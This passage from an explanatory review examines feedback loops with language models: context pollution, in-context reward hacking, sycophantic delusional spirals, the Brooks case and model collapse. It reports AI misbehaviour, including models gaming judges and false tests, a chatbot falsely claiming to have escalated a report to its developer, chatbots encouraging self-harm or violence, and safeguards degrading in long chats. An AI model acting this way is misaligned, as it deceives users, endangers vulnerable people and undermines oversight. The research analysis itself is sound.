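In a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with these long replacements and by 0.069 with the short ones. The benefit therefore came from removing the content of the replies, not from shortening the history. Of the tests on realistic tasks here, this one best isolates the effect of the model's own output.

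The small average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores by 0.22 on a task that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 0.13 in programming, where an earlier draft is presumably useful. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.15. Some of the harm may come from the method, because the simulated user had written its later messages in response to the original replies, and these messages may make less sense after "Acknowledged".

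Among the pass-or-fail conversations, the edit turned 51% of the failures into successes and 15% of the successes into failures. These percentages need to be compared with the results of regenerating the last reply without the edit, which would also turn some failures into successes. A further experiment needs the same comparison. Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and in 64% of them at least one replacement improved the score. But each conversation had about six chances to improve. If a rerun with no edit succeeded 15% of the time, six independent reruns would produce at least one success in 62% of conversations. When the researchers repeated 60 of the strongest replacements twice more, 17 did not give the same kind of result every time.

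In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of simulated ones. They had three open reasoning models and GPT-5.2 continue chats from public collections, with the earlier replies kept in full, each summarised in one sentence, or removed. GPT-5 judged the results. The summaries often worked as well as the full replies or better, and made new replies about 25% shorter. Removing the earlier replies lowered quality modestly.

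In one example from Huang and colleagues, a user asked for a program that groups data with a method called UMAP and later asked for another method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting that suited only UMAP from its earlier program, which introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that program was left out of the context. Huang and colleagues call this context pollution, and their results suggest that reasoning models can also have this problem.

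In the main experiment, however, the earlier replies came from the collections, and the tested models may not have written them. The experiment therefore measured the effect of assistant replies in general rather than of a model's own replies. A follow-up test that put each model's own replies back into the history gave similar results. The summaries also shortened the context, which alone may have helped. About 36% of the user messages needed no history, which partly explains why so much of it could be removed.

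The labels in a conversation's history can affect whether a model keeps its role. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) had one model play a client with a set personality and another play an adviser. In one version, the software gave each model a transcript with fixed role labels. In the other, it marked every message as the model's own or its partner's. Human annotators found that a model took over its partner's role in 9 to 82% of conversations with fixed labels, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the second kind of label. Some apparent drift may therefore come from confusion about who said what, which developers can fix without changing the model.

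### From short tests to long runs

Short tests can hide large differences in how long a model works without a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, it has an even chance of completing

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without a mistake. This is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. Sinha and colleagues also asked leading models of 2025 to add up as many numbers as possible in a single reply. GPT-5 was still right at least 80% of the time with 2,176 numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 with 432. On the same assumptions, their accuracy per step was 99.99% and 99.95%. A test of single steps would have scored both at practically 100%.

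Assuming constant accuracy can also make a forecast too optimistic. In the version with one word per turn, Qwen3 32B got almost every first step right, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, about half would still have been free of errors after 69 turns.

Short tests are a much better guide to overall quality. The 13 models in Laban and Hayashi's full set of tasks rank in nearly the same order by average score whether they get complete instructions or instructions in pieces, with a correlation of about 0.95 between the two rankings. A model that scores much higher than another in one setting nearly always scores higher in the other.

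For a single kind of task, the short test can be a poor guide to how models compare when instructions arrive in pieces. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.54 for the task that requires calls to other software. Cohere's Command A and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same on that task with complete instructions (98.5 and 97.8), but 72.0 and 36.3 when the instructions arrived in pieces.

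## Loops that run through users and the outside world

In the conversations described so far, software usually played the user or replayed messages that someone had written in advance. A real person may come to believe something because of a reply, and the next message then comes from a changed person. An agent's output can also change a file or draw a reaction from an audience, and the result comes back as input. If u is the state of the user or the surroundings, one round of such a loop is

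y(t) = F(x(t))

u(t+1) = G(u(t), y(t))

x(t+1) = x(t), followed by y(t) and M(u(t+1))

The model F turns the context x into the output y. G describes how the user changes on reading y, and M gives the message the user then writes. Anyone with the weights can run F as often as they like, but running the model alone can't reproduce the loop, because nobody has a copy of G and M for a particular person.

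### Chasing the feedback

Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, as when a student learns an examiner's favourite phrases. In AI it usually arises during training, when an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score. In-context reward hacking can happen without any change to the weights, because feedback enters the context and influences later outputs.

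In an early example, from the 2024 paper *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement. The tweets became more toxic as the model optimised them, according to *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). The reactions came from simulated people, so the example doesn't show how a real audience would have responded.

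Pan and colleagues tested whether a score can rise while the quality it measures does not. They had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. A second copy of GPT-3.5 acted as the judge, giving feedback and marks out of ten. Three people then marked each version by the same criteria. The judge's marks ended well above the human marks, which fell in the last round.

A fresh copy of the judge, which was given one essay at a time without the history, gave marks close to the human ones. This counts against one of Pan and colleagues' explanations, that the revisions exploited weaknesses the author and judge shared as copies of one model, because the fresh judge was the same model and should have made the same mistake. The history in the context must have mattered, but not only because of its length. The gap between the judge's marks and the human marks was clear when author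 and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when one was given more than the other. GPT-4 inflated its marks less.

More recent models have a related problem with false feedback. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected answers of two tests in each. If a program should square a number, the swapped tests might give 9 as the answer for 2 and 4 as the answer for 3. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. A model with a correct program should have left it unchanged, but all six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, got worse over the rounds. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit a false test and change it back after a true one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often accumulated errors.

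"Hacking" is a harsh word for following a test that the programmer supplied, even though the problem statement contradicted it. Chen and colleagues reduced the effect by training on histories that contained false tests. Over eight revisions, the success rate of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights fell from 47.0% to 41.4% without this training and rose from 47.7% to 50.5% with it. The trained model did slightly worse on a separate benchmark, perhaps because it had also become less likely to act on correct feedback.

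Developers can also fix the instructions a model is trying to satisfy. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models at first exploited flawed instructions in 50 to 70% of cases. When the models revised the instructions, this problem typically fell by over 90%.

### How people change

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants on how the loop affects people. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

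The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it was trained on were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same 3% bias toward "more sad", it called every group sad, because it could do no better than always give the more common answer.

New participants then judged 300 groups each. They gave their own answer first, saw a partner's answer and could change their mind. The researchers varied both who the partner was and who the participants thought it was, with 50 people in each condition. The table gives the share of "more sad" among the answers people gave before they saw the partner's:

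| Partner | What participants believed | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | human | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| human | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| human | human | no significant change | no significant change |

Both the network's answers and the label "AI" therefore increased the bias. In the first condition, "more sad" answers averaged 6.4 percentage points above the participants' own starting level, about twice the 3-point bias in the data that trained the network, so the loop gain on this first trip was about 2. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they did not test whether a second trip would double the bias again, which would have required training a second network on the new participants' answers.

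The other experiments found smaller effects. In one, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 points. Their own estimates became 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 before. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In another experiment, with 100 people, the researchers showed participants pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which depicted white men. When asked who was most likely to be a financial manager, these participants chose a white man 38% of the time, up from 32% before they saw the pictures. The share did not rise in a group that saw abstract patterns instead.

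These are the best controlled results on how AI output changes people, because the researchers decided what each participant saw. They concern brief judgements about pictures, not beliefs people care about, and Glickman and Sharot did not measure how long the changes lasted. For conversation, the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a 2026 study in *Science* which found that flattering replies can make people less willing to repair a conflict, more trusting of the AI and more dependent on it.

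### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether it could lead even a rational person into a false belief. In their mathematical model, vaccines are safe, but a user is unsure whether they are safe or dangerous. In each round she says one or the other, with a probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot looks at two news headlines and reports one. Each headline has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one.

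With probability π, the chatbot says whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes up a headline if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two headlines at random. The user assumes that it always does the latter. She starts with a belief of 0.5 in the false claim and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After one headline that supports the false claim, her belief in it is

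0.5 · 0.6 / (0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.4) = 0.6

A second headline for the false claim that vaccines are dangerous raises her confidence in it to 0.69. Each headline for the true claim cancels one for the false claim, and a surplus of 12 headlines for the false claim makes her more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

The loop arises because her belief affects which opinion she voices, and this affects what she hears next. If q is her belief in the false claim, the next headline supports that claim with probability

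π · q + (1 − π) · 0.4

A chatbot that never lies can also mislead her by choosing which true headline to report. If she voices the false claim, it can find a true headline in favour unless both headlines oppose it, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she voices the true claim, it reports a headline for the false one only when it has no other, with probability 0.4² = 0.16. These rules give the following chances that the next headline supports the false claim:

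| Belief in the false claim | Impartial chatbot | Agrees half the time, may invent | Always agrees, true headlines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Above 0.5, her false belief grows more often than it shrinks. Each agreeable chatbot therefore creates a tipping point, similar to the 50% mark in the spelling loop. With the chatbot that agrees half the time, a single misleading headline brings her to that point. The impartial chatbot creates no tipping point, because what it reports does not depend on what she says.

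Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. When the chatbot always agreed and could invent headlines, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Even at π = 0.1, this share was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true headlines or warning users that it might be sycophantic lowered the share but did not remove the effect. Warned users were at greater risk from a moderately agreeable chatbot than from an extremely agreeable one, which was easier to recognise.

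The title overstates the danger to ideal reasoners. If the warned user has a correct picture of how the chatbot might behave, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false claim to 1 in 99, averaged over all the levels of agreeableness she considers possible. The large risks in the simulations fall on users who wrongly believe that the chatbot is impartial. Someone who ignored the chatbot or asked a doctor would be safer than the model's rational user, although Chandra and colleagues say that she sets an upper limit on how well real people could resist. The model does show that a user can spiral without mental illness or careless reasoning if she misplaces her trust and has no other source of information.

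### The Brooks case

In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversation with ChatGPT and came to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed the transcripts of more than a million words with his permission. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the US National Security Agency. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

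When Brooks realized that none of this was true, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it would escalate the matter. Later it said it had submitted several critical flags and that the case was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't do any of this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him. After he complained, the team sent general advice about errors in chatbot output.

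The transcripts show that a widely used chatbot could support Brooks's false beliefs for weeks, and that it kept making false statements after he had stopped believing the story. They do not show what he would have believed without ChatGPT, or how many users have had similar conversations. His case is some evidence against the idea that a warning is enough. According to Chandra and colleagues, Brooks had come to suspect that the chatbot was flattering him, and the spiral continued anyway.

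### Chat logs from 19 people

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Most of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o. Another language model labelled the messages, and people checked a sample. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within three messages.

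The researchers found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled it in about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide. For the 82 messages about violence towards others, the paper reports in one place that the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of cases, and in another that it did so in a third. The 17% is probably the share in which it discouraged violence.

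Conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send them.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same collection of logs to ask who influences whom, so the two studies are not independent evidence. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades over the following turns. They estimated its strength in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7:

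| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until it halves | Average over the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Mehta and colleagues found that a user's delusional message strongly affects the chatbot, but the effect soon fades. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasts much longer and is the largest on average. Their statistical model fitted the logs much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. They conclude that users tend to trigger sudden increases in delusional content, which the chatbot then sustains.

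Part of this has a simpler explanation. The statistical model gives each person a baseline, but not each conversation. If someone discusses a secret mission on Monday and recipes on Tuesday, nearly all of Monday's messages may count as delusional and none of Tuesday's. The persistence of a topic would then appear in the model as messages influencing one another. Human raters also disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional.

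### Whether the model or the user has changed

Defenders of the fixed-function view can reply that only the user changes in these cases. In the experiment with faces, the network stayed the same through all 300 trials while the participants' answers shifted. The chatbot in Chandra's model also follows one rule throughout. A tester could measure π with single calls, by stating an opinion and checking whether the reply supports it, and the developer could then train the model to agree less. On this view, the spiral requires no new kind of test for the model.

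The usual answer is that companies deploy a chatbot for people to use, so the relevant system includes those people. Measuring π alone is not enough to find the tipping point, which also depends on how much the user trusts the chatbot and what else she reads. A π that is harmless for a user who checks each claim can be dangerous for one who doesn't.

The fixed-function reply also leaves out drift in the model's own outputs, such as when it moves away from the assistant character in therapy-like conversations. OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, a news report, quotes its statement that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, a chatbot correctly suggests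 a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

This is consistent with the mathematical claim, since the weights do not degrade, but it is a serious problem for anyone who tests safeguards only on opening messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates intended to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges over time.

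Much of this dispute is about where to draw the boundary of the system, as in the argument over Wegner's interaction machines. A developer who wants to know what to repair should test the model on its own, with long and troubled conversation histories as well as short ones. Predicting harm also requires knowing how users respond. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has sent a harmful message. A tester can do this with a single call to the model and a suitable history.

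### Who began it, and how common it is

The order of messages in a log is not enough to establish whether the user or the chatbot caused the drift. Suppose a user asks whether a strange coincidence could be a sign, the chatbot says it could, and the user then announces a mission. The chatbot's answer may have created the belief, or the user may already have held it and asked for that reason. Some of the logged conversations seem to have begun as fiction or role-play that the user gradually came to believe, so the delusion may not have begun at any single message.

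Mehta and colleagues describe a rival explanation, that these users would have developed delusions anyway and the chatbot only supplied the theme. Radio and television have long featured in delusions without necessarily causing them. Trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical, but researchers can test the chatbot's part in the loop without experimenting on anyone. They could take a real log, replace the chatbot's earlier delusional replies with sober ones, and have the same model write the next reply. If it still endorsed the delusion just as often, that would count against the flywheel explanation. The test would not show how the user would have responded to the sober replies.

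The logs also do not show how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who said they had been harmed and left out logs with no sign of delusion. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support group that supplied many of the logs, had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, but a count of known cases does not show how many there are in total or how many would have occurred anyway. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 1 person in 10,000 develops a serious delusion each year for unrelated reasons. About 50,000 users would then develop one every year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would probably mention it in their chats. To detect an increase, researchers would need to compare rates among similar people who use chatbots to different degrees, or before and after a company makes its chatbot less agreeable. Moore and colleagues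 ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases, which would help with the second comparison.

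## What happens when outputs become training data

In the loops described so far, the weights stayed the same while the context or the user changed. When a company trains a new model on text that an older model generated, the function itself changes. If W(g) stands for the weights of generation g and D(g) for the text that this generation produces, the loop is

D(g) = text sampled from the model with weights W(g)

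W(g+1) = the result of training on D(g)

Each model is still a fixed function while people use it. If the training procedure also stays the same, the retraining loop follows a fixed rule too, and the questions about fixed points and loop gain apply to the weights instead of the text.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) described a decline over successive generations of models trained on earlier models' outputs, and called it model collapse. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million weights, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it generate the next 64. This produced a data set as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation. In one version of the experiment,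 later generations trained only on generated text, while in another, a random 10% of the original data stayed in the mix.

The researchers measured quality by perplexity on real articles. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1 in 34 has a perplexity of 34, so lower is better. The original model scored 115 before the extra training and 34 after it. Later generations did worse, but the decline was minor when they also trained on 10% of the original data. In *Position*, a critique of this research, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that in the work's 2023 preprint, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50% above the first model's level.

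The output in the article's best-known example deteriorates much more than that. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a confused paragraph on Revival architecture. Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. On the whole, later generations wrote more of what the first model was likely to produce, along with some sequences that it would almost never have produced.

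Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output no longer resembles the original data and often has much less variety. They trace both to three sources of error:

- Sampling error arises because a finite sample leaves some things out. They consider it the main source.
- Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks.
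- Approximation error arises when the training procedure misses the best fit, even with unlimited data.

Their software probably shifted the output further towards common text. It used beam search instead of sampling, keeping only the five most probable candidate continuations at each step. Rare continuations therefore had little chance of reaching the next training set, whatever the sample size.

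Sampling error alone also removes rare items first. Suppose a very simple model only counts how often each word occurs, then generates a new text of the same length by drawing words at those rates. A word that happens not to be drawn gets a probability of zero and can never return. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give a formula for this case. For a rare word that occurs c times in the original text, the chance that it survives k generations is about

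1 − e^(−c·s(k)), where s(1) = 1 and s(k+1) = 1 − e^(−s(k))

The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the original text | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

So a word's expected lifetime grows roughly in proportion to its original count. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model would be slow to forget anything fairly common. Unlike this simple model, a real language model generalises between words, so it can give some probability to a phrase missing from its training data.

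### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The same loss of variety appears with a normal distribution, the bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Each generation draws n numbers x(1), …, x(n) from the last curve and fits a new one by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The fitted mean and variance are

m = (1/n) · Σ x(i)

v = (1/n) · Σ (x(i) − m)²

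The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because m comes from the same sample and lies closer to its numbers than the true mean μ does. For any sample,

Σ (x(i) − μ)² = Σ (x(i) − m)² + n·(m − μ)²

If σ² is the variance of the curve that produced the sample, the left side averages nσ² and the last term averages σ². The remaining sum therefore averages (n − 1)σ², which makes the expected value of v equal to σ²·(n − 1)/n. After g generations, the expected variance is

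σ² · ((n − 1)/n)^g

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, so about 37% remains after 100 generations. With n = 1,000, about 90% remains. The expected variance follows the linear loop described earlier, with no push and a gain of 0.99 when n = 100, so its only fixed point is zero.

With n = 100, an average of 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations, but about half of all runs have less than 13% left. A minority of runs with large variances raises the average.

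Statisticians often correct the bias in the variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as Shumailov et al. and Suresh et al. do in their proofs. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance still goes to zero in practically every run. To see how both can be true, suppose each generation multiplies the variance by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 1, but one step of each kind leaves 0.75 of the original variance. Over many generations, a few runs with unusually many increases keep the average constant, while the variance in the rest shrinks toward zero.

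The mean also drifts, since each generation starts from the last generation's estimate. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this growth comes from the drifting mean, not from the loss of rare values. The growth also depends on whether the variance estimate divides by n − 1 or by n, a choice that hardly affects any single fit. With n − 1, the mean's expected squared displacement grows by σ²/n every generation, without limit. With n, each step is smaller on average than the last, and the total expected squared displacement never exceeds σ².

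### Replacing the data or adding to it

These calculations assume that each generation throws away all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the original data and every later batch. The two options correspond to the "replace" and "append" rules for text.

Researchers trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, then trained each new generation on stories generated by earlier models. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the error on held-out stories rose for every model size and temperature tested. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The larger training set does not explain the difference, because models trained on a purely synthetic set that grew at the same rate still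 got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories that Gerstgrasser and colleagues call real data. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping a fixed reference set, not of using human writing. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. The model's error still rose slowly, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

The researchers explain the benefit with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's expected error, they prove that the error of generation n with accumulated data is

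c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The batch added at generation i makes up 1/i of the data at that point, so its noise moves the fit by only 1/i as much. Squaring this gives 1/i², and the sum can never exceed π²/6, or about 1.64. The next table compares the rules, in multiples of c. The last row applies the same reasoning to an equal amount of new human data:

| Data used for generation n | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
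|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Growing, purely synthetic set | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Original data plus all synthetic batches | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Human data only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound to other statistical models. The bound is good protection against a runaway loop, but the last two rows show that a model trained on 100 batches, 99 of them synthetic, is still worse than one trained on the first batch alone. If those 99 batches had been human data, they would have cut the error to a hundredth.

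This gap helps explain how two seemingly contradictory results can both hold. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that collapse can be worse in larger models. It compares training on the mixture with training on real data alone, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows forever.

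In such theories, as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress, according to the survey *Context Collapse* (2026). Whether this matters depends on where progress stops. Suppose someone estimates an average, and 0.1% of the data comes from a generator that is off by one standard deviation. More data will not remove the resulting error of a thousandth of a standard deviation. Even with purely human data, though, the error would typically take about a million observations to shrink to that size.

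Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues interpreted the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids it.

### Which assumption fits real training

Accumulation describes web data better than replacement does, because old pages are not deleted when a new model appears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point to Meta's Llama models, whose training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then 15 trillion, but they say only that human and machine text "presumably" both accumulated in them. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise describe their realistic conditions as what they believe leading companies do. Two of their four authors also worked on the accumulation experiments, so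 the two papers' judgements are not independent.

Those who argue against sudden, total collapse have a strong case, because the alarming results mostly depend on discarding the original data. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat. A company can keep all its old text but lose variety in its newer text, such as writing about events that happened after machine writing became common.

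Newer theories ask how much human data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) treats retraining as a feedback loop with chance and proves that the models stay within a limited distance of a stable state if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. The bell curve shows why a steady supply helps. If 10 of every 100 numbers come from the original curve, the expected variance follows, apart from small effects of the wandering mean,

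v(g+1) = 0.99 · (0.1·σ² + 0.9·v(g))

This loop has a push as well as a gain, and it levels off at about 91% of the original variance instead of zero.

Training one generation of models on another's output may sometimes improve the data. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that networks trained on one another's output can settle on well-structured data. The result holds for simplified networks, and the researchers say the theory needs extending to cover more realistic ones.

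### Filtering and verification

Developers who can check a model's outputs can train on only those that pass. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of programming problems, and automatic tests accept 95% of the correct programs and 5% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the accepted programs would be correct. The tests add information that the model did not supply, so the training loop is no longer closed.

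*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic data did much better than unverified data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written set, but its own analysis concerns linear regression. Verification works better for programs and mathematics than for essays, which have no clear standard to check against. It also doesn't help with problems the model never solves, because there are no correct solutions to keep. Filtering for correctness can therefore raise the average quality of the training set while removing its hardest and rarest cases.

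Another option is to find machine-written text before training. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala (2026) proposes scoring a whole collection by the variety of its words, the loss of rare phrases, and how much its predictability varies, as measured by several reference models. The tests were small, covered only English, and used text from a single round of generation or text constructed by people, so they don't show how well the score would detect many rounds of reuse.

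### When a model changes the data it learns from

A model can affect its successor's training data without writing any of it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) calls predictions "performative" when they influence the outcomes they predict. It gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new outcomes, the new model learns partly from the effects of the old one's predictions.

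Let θ stand for the numbers that define the model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The data are ε-sensitive to the model if, for every pair of models,

distance(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · |θ − θ′|

The distance between the distributions is the smallest average distance the data must move to turn one into the other. With ε = 0.3, changing the model by 1 shifts the data by at most 0.3 on average. With ε = 0, changing the model does not change the data, which is the usual assumption in machine learning.

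Retraining picks the model θ(t+1) with the lowest average loss on the data D(θ(t)), where the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Two properties of the loss matter. Its slope may change by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the model, and it must curve upwards everywhere with a curvature of at least γ, like a bowl. Write G(θ) for the model that retraining produces from D(θ). The argument then has three steps:

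1. If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most ε·d.
2. This difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most β·ε·d.
3. Since the bowl has a curvature of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most β·ε·d/γ.

In one line,

|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) · |θ − θ′|

This is the definition of a contraction, with k = εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, then k is below 1 and repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting model.

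A version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example, restated for loans, shows what this model is like. Without any predictions, 70% of one group of borrowers default and 30% of another. The model predicts rates of 50% plus θ and 50% minus θ, and each prediction moves the true rate by a fifth of θ in the same direction. Retraining then gives

θ(t+1) = 0.2 + 0.2·θ(t)

Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, then settles at 0.25. The bank now predicts 75% and 25%, and exactly those shares default. Its records match the predictions, although the predictions caused part of the gap between the two rates. The squared error would be slightly lower if the bank predicted 83% and 17%, because this would push the true rates to 77% and 23% and make individual outcomes easier to predict. A stable model is therefore not always the most accurate one, and neither is necessarily good for the borrowers.

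Retraining can also cycle. In another example from the paper, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, much as drivers might avoid a road because an app predicts a jam. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No ε covers this case, because a tiny change in the model can reverse every outcome.

Some loops respond less strongly because part of the data does not depend on the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if α measures this independent part, the contraction factor shrinks from εβ/γ to (1 − α)·εβ/γ. When α is one half, a factor of 1.5, which does not guarantee convergence, becomes 0.75, which does. Independent data stabilise this loop much as human data stabilise the bell-curve loop.

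The theorem doesn't apply to large language models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any one of its assumptions fails, and a neural network's loss is not a single bowl-shaped function of its weights. Retraining might still converge, but this theorem can't prove that it will. Convergence alone wouldn't be reassuring either, since the bell curve in the fully synthetic loop also converges, to a variance of zero.

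### What is known about leading models

Leading companies train on model output. DeepSeek, for example, used 800,000 generated samples, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop inside the company's own training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI later found that the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy replies therefore averaged about 80 times as many mentions as other replies.

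A training reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI checked. Use of these words spread to replies without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI also found many examples containing the two words in the data for fine-tuning GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which rewarded replies become training examples, which makes the words even more common.

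Here a rare word became common instead of disappearing, and the cause was a biased reward rather than sampling error. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of reusing the replies from the effect of the reward, which could have spread the habit without any reuse. The case shows that such a loop can exist in a leading company's training, but not how strong it was.

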